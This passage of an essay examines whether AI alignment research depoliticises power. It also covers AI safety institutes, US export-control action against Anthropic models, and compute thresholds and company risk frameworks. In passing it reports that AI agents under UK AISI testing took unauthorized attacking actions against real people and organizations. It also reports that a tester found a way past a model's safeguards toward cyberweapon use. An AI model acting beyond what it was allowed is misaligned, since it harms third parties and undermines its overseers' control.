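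In Lesotho, planners responded to disappointing results with a wider project. Dobbe sees a similar habit in software. Because code is easy to change, companies under competitive pressure add another layer to correct a fault when they should reconsider the whole design. He thinks much of AI safety works this way, with developers taking a large model as given and adding training and filters to control its output. Casper notes that earlier safety agendas addressed problems with limited resemblance to today's, but the field still drew up new agendas.

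But researchers in any field respond to failure with more research. After a cancer trial fails, they usually run another, and nobody concludes that oncology is an anti-politics machine. Research should be judged by whether it gets results that people can check, and some alignment research does. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports on versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 model that were trained on people's ratings of its answers. People preferred the answers of a trained version with 1.3 billion adjustable settings to those of the original, which had 175 billion. Ratings are an imperfect test, because people may favor an answer that flatters them, but the livestock project at Thaba-Tseka had no comparable success.

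### The failures are real

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, AI agents that the institute was testing for hacking ability took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. In October, UK AISI published a further investigation into why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued an unapproved attack.

Some critics think describing AI systems as agents is itself a way of avoiding politics. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, argues that these systems have no intentions of their own, and that calling them agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that build and use them. The incident shows the limits of this argument. Whether or not Mythos 5 had intentions, it did something its testers had not asked for, and no purpose that AISI or Anthropic had in mind explains the attack.

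Rehak's concern about responsibility still applies, though. AISI had chosen to run its tests with access to the open internet and with some safety filters switched off. Those choices helped cause the incident, so a good account of it has to include them as well as the model's behavior.

The largest difference between the two cases is that alignment researchers describe something that does happen, while the economists' basic description of Lesotho was wrong. The researchers' account may be incomplete, but a government that ignored it and dealt only with ownership and market power would still face models that attack things they should not.

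### A company in place of a state

In Ferguson's case, bureaucratic state power expanded, but critics of AI safety usually have a different beneficiary in mind. Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* that the real story of AI is that a small network of companies and investors is gaining control of money, data centers and chips. They call safety one of five "decoys" that draw attention away from this. The other four are arguments about what AI is, whether it is inevitable, what it will disrupt, and how to regulate it as a technology. They argue that decoys also help the network grow, because critics who argue about the details of AI add to AI's importance.

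Vertesi and her colleagues argue that a company warning that AI could destroy humanity can present itself as the organization best placed to prevent that. It pays for conferences and technical research, which reassure the public, and it can sell a safer product. They point to Anthropic, most of whose leaders left OpenAI because they thought it was not taking existential risk seriously enough. They see such differences between companies as part of how the market for AI develops. In their view, industry builds some decoys deliberately and well-meaning critics create others, so this does not require a plot.

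This explanation resembles Ferguson's account of effects without a conspiracy, but it has less evidence behind it. Ferguson spent time in Thaba-Tseka and could point to the prison, the police station and the fields the government took. Vertesi and her colleagues offer a theoretical argument with examples, and they do not measure whether attention to safety has reduced attention to corporate power. They also count many things as decoys. In their view, even consulting affected communities can serve the industry by making its plans look inevitable. If criticism and participation both help the companies, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. But they name some measures they would not call decoys, such as stronger antitrust enforcement and higher taxes on capital gains, so a skeptic could ask whether governments that take up AI safety become less willing to adopt them.

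Replacing the state with a company also changes what would count as an instrument-effect. The planners in Lesotho did not set out to strengthen the ruling party, so its gains were a side effect. AI companies openly set out to make money. If safety research helps them do that, the profit may be a return on investment rather than a side effect. Casper observes how convenient it is that the alignment goals companies call necessary could also bring them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic institutions.

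The term "instrument-effect" fits better where researchers had no commercial aim and helped the companies anyway. The best candidate is training on people's ratings. Safety researchers helped develop it to get systems to do what people want, and it also made chatbots much more useful to paying customers. Casper lists alignment algorithms among the community's investments whose net benefit for safety he considers doubtful at best. But the commercial effect does not prove that the work failed as safety research, because a model that follows instructions better may be both safer and easier to sell.

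### Researchers who do talk about power

The coordinator at Thaba-Tseka said that his staff had to stay out of politics, but many safety researchers are constantly involved in it. When Casper posted his essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical researchers, a researcher there replied that practically every colleague he could think of constantly talked about governance and competition between companies. He added that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organizations, had left technical work for AI governance. He also compared alignment to designing secure laboratories for dangerous viruses, where it makes sense for one group to improve the laboratories while a second persuades scientists to use them and a third argues that some of the research should not happen.

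Casper answered that large parts of the community nevertheless act as if technical alignment were sufficient, including most people who work on detecting deception or understanding how models work internally. His critic thought this was circular, since anyone who defines the community as its technical specialists will find that it does technical work. The critic has the stronger argument about the field as a whole, but Casper's complaint is stronger against the companies, which he said were his main audience.

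Another commenter came much closer to what Ferguson described. He expected AI far more capable than people to make today's institutional problems obsolete, because he saw "most coordination problems being things you can solve by being smarter". Some political problems do come from ignorance or poor organization, but landlords and tenants can understand each other perfectly and still want different rents. Treating their conflict as a shortage of intelligence is about the purest way to render politics technical. Casper objected that people could use such views to justify harmful actions.

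Others in the movement worry about their own influence. A speaker at an effective altruism conference in Boston warned that AI safety could do serious damage by centralizing power over AI, or through badly designed regulation that made safety techniques harder to use. He wanted the movement to think harder about politics over the next twenty years. Warnings like this do not give the public any more say, but they are very different from the World Bank reports, which did not discuss Lesotho's government.

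Outsiders can also challenge the field. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue containing Ahmed's study, told Hendrix that reviewers elsewhere had discouraged some of their authors from writing about power. Their account is evidence of pressure within computer science, though both editors are on one side of the argument. Two years later, Vertesi and her colleagues presented their attack on the industry at a major computing conference. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) finds that tensions between AI safety and AI ethics have increasingly surfaced in public debate. Activists have protested against the race to build more powerful AI, although Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticizes the technical community for raising the alarm before it had built a broad coalition. The public doesn't decide which goals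 a model follows mainly because a private company owns the model, and companies owned their models before anyone described the problem as alignment.

The table below applies Ferguson's six conditions to alignment research.

| Condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Experts describe a contested problem by causes they can treat and leave out power | Partly fits | Much technical work takes the developer's intentions as given, but the failures it describes are real and many researchers also write about power. |
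| An organization with money and staff acts on the description | Fits | Companies and governments pay for alignment teams, tests and grants. |
| The work has important effects that its aims do not explain, and usually fails by its own measures | Partly fits | Some methods made AI products more profitable, but they also produced answers that people measurably preferred. |
| Bureaucratic state power expands | Does not fit | The main beneficiaries that critics identify are companies and investors, and alignment research does not send people to government offices for permission. |
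| The technical description makes the problem and the growth of power harder to challenge | Does not fit | Critics, protesters and safety researchers argue about both in public, and private ownership does more than technical language to keep outsiders from deciding. |
| The effects form a regular pattern without a hidden plan | Partly fits | Technical training and the need for usable problems explain the narrow descriptions without a plot, but companies openly seek the commercial gains. |

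## Do AI safety institutes put decisions at one remove from elected politicians?

AI safety institutes mostly do not put decisions at one remove from politicians, because governments have given them very few decisions to make. The British and American institutes test advanced models and advise on what they find, but the companies that build the models decide whether to release them. Ministers have also kept firm control of the institutes, changing their names and priorities without passing a law. When the American government forced a company to withdraw two models in June 2026, it used export controls, a power unrelated to its testing center.

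### Two testing bodies

In November 2023 the British government turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented the founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), to Parliament. She did not need an Act of Parliament to create the institute, because it was part of her department. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI by testing models, carrying out research and sharing information with governments, companies and the public.

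The Taskforce's researchers became the institute's first staff, and the Taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, stayed on. Companies and civil society groups had also offered to lend staff. The government promised to fund the institute at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until 2030, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money.

The UK government said the institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. The institute also had no legal right to see a model. The leading companies had promised the Taskforce priority access, and the government hoped they would extend the promise to the institute. If its tests found something alarming, the institute could warn ministers and the developer, but the developer could still release the model.

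The American institute had a similar role. The Biden administration set it up at about the same time inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. NIST then signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and did not cover every leading company. Many of the other companies joined later, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that prefers this voluntary testing to new legislation. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts the American institute's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth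 of the British institute's.

The Bank of England is a poor comparison for either body because its Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates itself, while an AI institute's report that a model is dangerous doesn't oblige anyone to act.

### An agency that does decide

A better example of delegation outside economic policy is the National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which decides what drugs the National Health Service should pay for. Labour's Health Secretary, Frank Dobson, set it up in 1999. Until then local health bodies had made their own choices, so a patient's treatment could depend on her address, a problem people called the "postcode lottery".

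The Department of Health refers a drug to NICE, and a university team estimates its cost per extra year of life, counting a year in poor health as less than a full year. A committee of practitioners from outside NICE considers this estimate and evidence from the manufacturer, patients' groups and the department. If NICE recommends the drug, local health bodies have three months to start funding it.

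*Depoliticisation, Resilience and the Herceptin Post-Code Lottery Crisis* (Wood 2015) studies what happened to this arrangement under severe public pressure. In spring 2005, the drug company Roche announced that Herceptin, taken early, could halve the recurrence rate of an aggressive form of breast cancer. European regulators had not yet licensed it for that use, so NICE could not begin its appraisal, and local health bodies had to decide patient by patient. Women who were refused the drug took legal action. Campaigners delivered a petition with 34,000 signatures to Downing Street, and national newspapers published 87 articles on Herceptin in October alone.

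Ministers publicly gave way. The Health Secretary, Patricia Hewitt, said she wanted Herceptin to be widely used and told local bodies not to refuse it solely because of its cost. Tony Blair, the Prime Minister, suggested they go ahead and provide it. NICE announced a faster type of appraisal, starting with Herceptin, and recommended the drug in August 2006.

Despite appearances, Wood found little sign that the minister had put pressure on NICE. He interviewed 16 people involved and used a freedom of information request to obtain the emails about Herceptin between NICE and the department. There were only 25 in sixteen months, mostly about the referral, the press and the department's formal part in the consultation. He attributes this to "institutional double glazing". The department was two steps away from the decision, since NICE appointed the committee and then left it alone. One NICE director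 told him that if the chief executive went to the committees, "they would all resign". Officials at both NICE and the department also thought that medical experts should decide.

Emails leave out phone calls and private meetings, as Wood acknowledges. A bigger limitation is that the committee gave ministers the answer they wanted, so we don't know whether the double glazing would have survived a refusal. Ministers also bypassed NICE by pressing local bodies to pay for the drug before NICE had decided. The appraisal itself seems to have withstood public pressure, but that pressure changed its timing and what patients could get in the meantime.

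An AI safety institute makes no comparable decision. If its staff found that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, campaigners who wanted to stop the release would have to petition the company or ask ministers for a new law. Ministers could not reply that the matter was up to the institute, as Hewitt's department could say of NICE, so they could not use the institute to escape blame for the outcome.

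Some scholars whom Wood cites think that NICE politicized the rationing of drugs. Doctors and local managers had always rationed treatment quietly, and NICE turned this into a national decision with published reasons that people could attack. An AI institute could have a similar effect even without power over releases, but only if it published its tests, which would give the public something definite to argue about.

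### Did the release decision move?

Companies were already deciding whether to release their models before the institutes were created, so the decision was already in what Hay calls the private sphere. Asking a company to let officials test its model first does not depoliticize that decision and, if anything, slightly politicizes it.

In the United States, Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the information became a private matter again unless a company chose to share it. This shift from government to the private sphere fits Hay's description of depoliticization well, although the order had never given the government a say over whether models were released.

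A critic might answer that an institute can depoliticize a decision it does not make, by giving the impression that somebody competent is in charge. Donelan's foreword to the UK government paper offers some support for this. She wanted to move the discussion of AI "from the speculative and philosophical" toward the scientific and empirical, which would favor people who can run tests over people who object to the whole enterprise. But she also rejected the idea that AI is fate, writing that it is "not a natural phenomenon that is happening to us" and that people have the power to direct it. To show that the institute reassured people, the critic would need evidence that they stopped asking who controls releases once it existed, and in the United States, at least, people have been asking more often.

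### New names and new priorities

By February 2025 Labour was in power, and its Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the British body would be renamed the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In 2023 the UK government had listed "societal impacts", including biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy, among four priorities for testing.

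Dropping bias from the institute's remit was a political choice about which harms deserve the state's attention. Someone who loses a job offer because of a biased hiring system might reasonably have chosen differently. But Kyle made the choice himself and announced it, so he was not using experts to avoid responsibility. The Chancellor chooses the Bank of England's inflation target in a similar way, but the law gives the Bank a lasting purpose of its own, while the institute's purpose was set out only in a policy paper.

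Four months later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. A slide presentation by NIST (2025) describes the new center as "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government. Its tasks included helping industry develop voluntary standards and making voluntary agreements with developers, according to SSTI, an organization that follows American innovation policy. The Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift from making AI systems reflect human values to protecting them from outside threats such as cyberattacks.

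In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies were still using the old term in December. CAISI was renamed CAISSI, and its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes its role in almost the same words as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

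### An order, and then a letter

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, describes it as a weaker version of a draft that Trump rejected in May, hours before he was due to sign it. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they share it with selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, decides which models the scheme covers, using a classified test of their hacking ability. NIST has only a consultative role.

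The order repeatedly describes these arrangements as voluntary and states that it creates no licensing requirement. According to an 8 June analysis on the legal website Just Security, the courts would immediately block any attempt to introduce licensing without authority from Congress.

Four days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two newest and most powerful models. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

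The department appears to have relied on export-control law. This lets it send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement at once and without public consultation. Officials had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown calls their use against AI models unprecedented. Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible but had doubts about its reach, because a foreigner who uses a model over the internet never receives a copy of it. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to such remote access, which suggests its members did not think existing law covered it.

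The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had uncovered a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or an agreed limit. The government was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over a Pentagon blacklisting, so outsiders could not easily tell whether officials were worried about the model or hostile to the company.

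By the end of June the department had let Anthropic release its technology to certain trusted partners, and the company restored both models on 1 July. OpenAI had planned a public launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. The wider launch had to wait for official approval in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, argues that after Anthropic's experience no company could treat such a request as optional. The Center is a liberal think tank that regularly opposes Trump, but the sequence of events supports Conner's argument.

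The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. In mid-October, the public still could not read the framework or find out which models it covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

### A reserve power?

Depoliticization theory allows for reserve powers, such as the Treasury's power to give the Bank of England directions. The Act that sets out the Bank's job also limits when ministers may use that power.

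The letter to Anthropic differed from a reserve power in almost every respect. A reserve power lets politicians override a body to which they have delegated a decision, but this decision was Anthropic's to begin with. Congress had written the export-control law with other technologies in mind, so the company could not have known in advance what would trigger it. Another article on Just Security noted at the time that the government had not published the letter, its reasons or its legal basis.

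Burnham's account, in which governments keep control without taking much responsibility, can still explain part of what happened. A government that calls its framework voluntary and leaves most releases to companies can avoid blame when a release goes badly, but can still stop any release it dislikes. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", and his administration did not say how it would check that they complied.

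Officials made little effort to hide their part in the June events. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, celebrated the action against Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government had asked for the limited launch. A politician who wanted to put a decision at one remove would be unlikely to celebrate it. Direct political control describes the episode better, and the theory of institutional depoliticization does not predict it.

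The episode also shows that "politicization" has two meanings. In Hay's scheme, the decision to release Fable was politicized because it moved from the private sphere to the governmental one. But politicization is also supposed to open a choice to public challenge, and although voters knew who had stopped the release, they could not read the evidence or the rules. The two meanings coincide in the usual British cases because a minister who takes back a decision has to defend it in Parliament.

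The NSA director's role is just as hard to classify. The order lets the director, an unelected official with technical staff, decide which models the framework covers, much as Brown let the Bank of England set interest rates. But the director answers to the Secretary of Defense and the President, and the test is secret. The secrecy makes the decision harder for outsiders to challenge than NICE's decisions are for drug companies, and the chain of command makes it easier for a president to influence.

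### The White House moves closer

CAISI has become less independent since the spring. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the next director resigned in July after three months, and that the head of NIST has filled in since. Lutnick had already invited two White House officials to help run the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news website The Information, reports that in October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior staff to the White House, where they would report to those two officials. That month Trump also put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new AI task force, with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

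Wood judged NICE's independence partly by how rarely the department contacted it about Herceptin. CAISI would fail that test badly if its senior staff worked for the White House. In August, members of Congress also began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The center still publishes other material on its NIST news page, including an item on a Chinese model that came out in August and a request for comments, open until February 2027, on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task.

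Some critics of the new arrangement want the center to be further from politicians. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" who would make policy in the public interest. Others quoted in the ABC News report think being close to Trump could bring the center more attention and money. Siegel Singh is asking for something like NICE, but independence alone would not achieve that, because CAISSI would still only give advice. Congress would first have to require testing before release and decide who could act on the results. The Congressional Research Service lists mandatory testing among the options lawmakers might consider.

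## What political choices are inside compute thresholds, risk tiers and technical standards?

Compute thresholds, risk tiers and technical standards determine which companies have legal duties, how much danger other people have to live with, and who writes the details. These are political choices even when they are expressed as numbers or engineering terms. The closest idea in depoliticization theory is rule-based depoliticization, the tactic behind Labour's golden rule on borrowing, though applying it to AI is an inference. It fits compute thresholds only loosely, because legislators chose the numbers in public and can still change them, but it fits European technical standards better. The public has least influence over how much risk to accept, because the rules mostly require companies to decide that for themselves.

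### Counting operations

Engineers measure the computation used to train an AI model in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Act classes such a model as posing "systemic risk", so its provider must assess and reduce the dangers, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) sets a threshold ten times higher, defining a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

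Engineers estimate training compute with a simple formula:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable settings), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how each parameter should change, for a total of about six.

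Take a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25

This model is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Its developer would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach the Californian threshold of 10^26 operations. With the original 15 trillion tokens, a model of just over 110 billion parameters would cross the European threshold. The formula is approximate. It leaves out the training that developers do after the main run, which SB 53 expressly counts. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N should include only the parameters used.

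Compute thresholds use the number of operations in training as a proxy for a model's danger. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that regulating models by what they can do would be more direct. But governments often learn what a model can do only after a company has trained or even released it, whereas a company knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts. Belfield also likes that only a few rich companies can afford the largest training runs, so the burden falls on those best able to bear it.

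Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Cohere develops AI models and has an interest in lighter rules, but many independent experts share some of its doubts. Respondents to the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) disagreed about how useful compute thresholds are. Some liked them because outsiders can verify them, and others thought companies could game them. Most agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk.

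### Who has to comply

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| The 400-billion-parameter example | Covered | Not covered |
| Other tests | The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold | The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Who chose the number | European Parliament and Council | State Legislature and Governor |
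| Who can change it | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at the European threshold cost tens of millions of euros, which only a handful of companies were then spending. In July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models published a statement, which appears with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They said they had assumed the code would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but some estimates suggested that hundreds of models would cross the 10^25 threshold within a few years. The experts asked the Commission to consider raising the threshold or to make it easier for companies to contest their classification. Companies can already contest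 it by showing that their model lacks the relevant capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A year after the statement, the Act's threshold had not changed.

Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". How it should do this depends on what the law is for, which more accurate measurements of compute would not settle. If the main danger comes from abilities that no earlier model had, it makes sense to raise the threshold as models improve. If the danger is that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, that model remains dangerous after a competitor trains a bigger one, and a higher threshold would release the first model's developer from duties that may still be useful.

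California's revenue test involves a similar choice. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a basic transparency report and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but only larger companies must also publish a safety framework. The compromise is defensible, although lower revenue does not make a company's model safer. In the law, the Legislature explained that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and it acknowledged that they might one day pose catastrophic risks too.

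Legislators debated all this in public. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2024 and then convened experts to propose a framework. The Legislature passed SB 53 the following year, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the Legislature can change them. The European arrangement is closer to what Burnham described, since the Commission can change the threshold without new legislation and Parliament must object to stop it.

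The best reply to the charge of depoliticization is that anyone can see a compute threshold and do the multiplication. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) argues that every way of analyzing policy contains value choices, and that what matters is whether they are "visible, documented, and contestable". The test was meant for tools that compare AI policies, but it also works for thresholds. A company planning a training run can find out in advance whether SB 53 will apply, which Anthropic could not do with the export-control order of June 2026. A critic can also say that the line is in the wrong place. But the number does not show every choice behind it. Until the code's drafters said they had about 5 to 15 companies in mind, few people reading "10^25" would have guessed it.

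### Who decides how much risk is too much?

A compute threshold determines which companies have duties, but not how dangerous a model has to be before its developer must hold it back. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to set that limit themselves. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless they took adequate precautions. If no precaution could keep a model's risk below the threshold, they would not develop or release it.

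The companies were to define these thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They also had to explain how, "if at all", the public and other outsiders took part in assessing the risks. A company could therefore meet this commitment by explaining that the public had no part. Governments at the summit separately agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but the companies' promises did not depend on those thresholds.

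Most of the resulting company policies, or frontier safety frameworks, use capability thresholds. Each threshold describes something a model might be able to do, such as give a novice serious help in making a weapon, and what the company will do if tests show that it can. Capabilities are easier to test than the probability of a disaster, but a company can set a capability threshold without saying what probability of disaster it will accept.

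The Seoul commitments also called for each company to explain how it chose its thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of company policies by a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, found that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its thresholds. Google DeepMind said it identified its "critical capability levels" through "ongoing analysis", but neither version 2 nor version 3 of its framework gave the details.

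Companies can also rewrite these policies. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. Version 3, in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause on its own, on the grounds that this would achieve little if competitors carried on. Both companies' reasons are understandable, but the risk they will accept now depends partly on what their competitors accept, even though the people exposed to that risk have not become any more willing to bear it.

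### Company thresholds become law

Europe and California have since turned parts of this voluntary system into law, or into a way of complying with the law, while leaving the main choice with the companies. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission endorsed it. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. A company that does not sign must show compliance another way.

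Under the safety chapter, each company defines its own "systemic risk tiers". The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable, allowing a safety margin for errors in its tests, and goes ahead only if they are. It has to justify these decisions to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the largest models, and give the office an unredacted copy of its framework. The AI Office can therefore question a threshold it finds too permissive, but it does not set one in advance.

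SB 53 gives Californian officials even fewer standards to enforce. A large developer must publish how it defines and assesses its own thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a developer breaks its own framework, but a developer that announces a high tolerance for risk and sticks to it has complied with that part of the law.

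This is an odd case for the theory. A law that makes companies write down and defend their thresholds moves the issue up Hay's ladder, but the legislators also delegated the choice of limit to the companies being regulated, when they could have set it themselves. This goes further than the delegation to the Bank of England, whose inflation target comes from the Chancellor, or to NICE, which did not let drug manufacturers decide which drugs were worth buying.

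### What measurement cannot settle

Suppose that researchers can estimate the chance that a model will cause a disaster killing a million people. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 each year, the expected number of deaths is:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 a year

If better safeguards reduce the chance to 1 in a million, the expected number falls to one death a year. If researchers disagree about these estimates, more testing could help them agree. But they can't determine by testing whether 100 expected deaths a year is acceptable, or one, or how long the company should delay a useful medical product while it reduces the number from 100 to one.

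Even the expected number of deaths doesn't show whether people would die a few at a time or all at once. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. In a population of a million, that is 100 deaths a year, the same expected number as in the AI example. But under Starr's limit about 100 people would die every year, while in the AI example there would probably be no deaths for thousands of years and then a million at once. Many people would consider the single disaster far worse because it could destroy a whole city and everyone's families with it, though others would count each life equally however it ends.

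California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If a model caused twenty separate incidents that each killed ten people, the 200 deaths would not meet that definition. There may be good reasons to deal with such deaths under other laws, but those reasons are not technical.

Some technical researchers make the same point. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) list many tools that could help governments test and monitor AI. They also warn against relying only on technical fixes for problems that are "often normative", partly because this can mean a lack of democratic oversight.

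### Did AI developers displace society's thresholds?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) use Starr's work to make the most detailed case that AI developers have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and focus mainly on military uses of AI. Their complaint is close to depoliticization, though they do not use the term.

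Khlaaf and Myers West begin with Starr's view that an engineer in a democracy should estimate risks and leave it to society's decision-makers to judge which are acceptable. They say the United States broadly followed this approach when it set limits for nuclear power and other dangerous technologies through elected representatives, regulators and experts. Governments have not agreed on any such limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organizations filled this gap with limits that suit the rapid adoption of AI, and justified those limits by citing an arms race with China and speculative existential risks.

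They also accuse the field of borrowing the vocabulary of safety engineering without its discipline. In safety engineering, a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The required level of safety is set beforehand. The most demanding class of protective equipment, for example, may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Google DeepMind's framework instead used a safety case to help set the target. Other company documents promised that models would not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the term or saying how unlikely such an event had to be. A system could meet a standard that vague and still fail the requirements for a power station or a weapon.

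"Displaced" is accurate where a standard already existed, as it does for many military systems. It is too strong for general-purpose chatbots because, as Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge, there was no agreed limit to displace. The nuclear example is also less democratic than they suggest, since the specific threshold they cite was the recommendation of Starr, an engineer from the industry. Their treatment of autonomous AI behavior as speculative is also outdated, because agents that UK AISI was testing attacked real people and organizations in July 2026.

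None of this justifies the present arrangement, though. An AI company estimates the danger of its own model, decides whether that danger is acceptable and makes money if it releases the model. Even an honest company would struggle to keep those decisions separate.

Defenders of the frameworks can reply that a written threshold is better than an executive's private judgment. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* describes how Google reported in spring 2025 that a version of Gemini had passed the company's "early warning alert threshold" for help with cyberattacks. Without the threshold, Google might have had nothing to report. People could criticize Anthropic for dropping its promise to pause only because the promise was in writing. The new rules build on such written commitments. SB 53 gives large developers 30 days to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks,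 and the European code requires a record of what changed and why.

This reply shows that the frameworks make criticism easier, but not that critics can change the result. In California, a company may also redact parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, and its reports to the state about risks from models it uses internally are exempt from the public records law.

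### European standards and their authors

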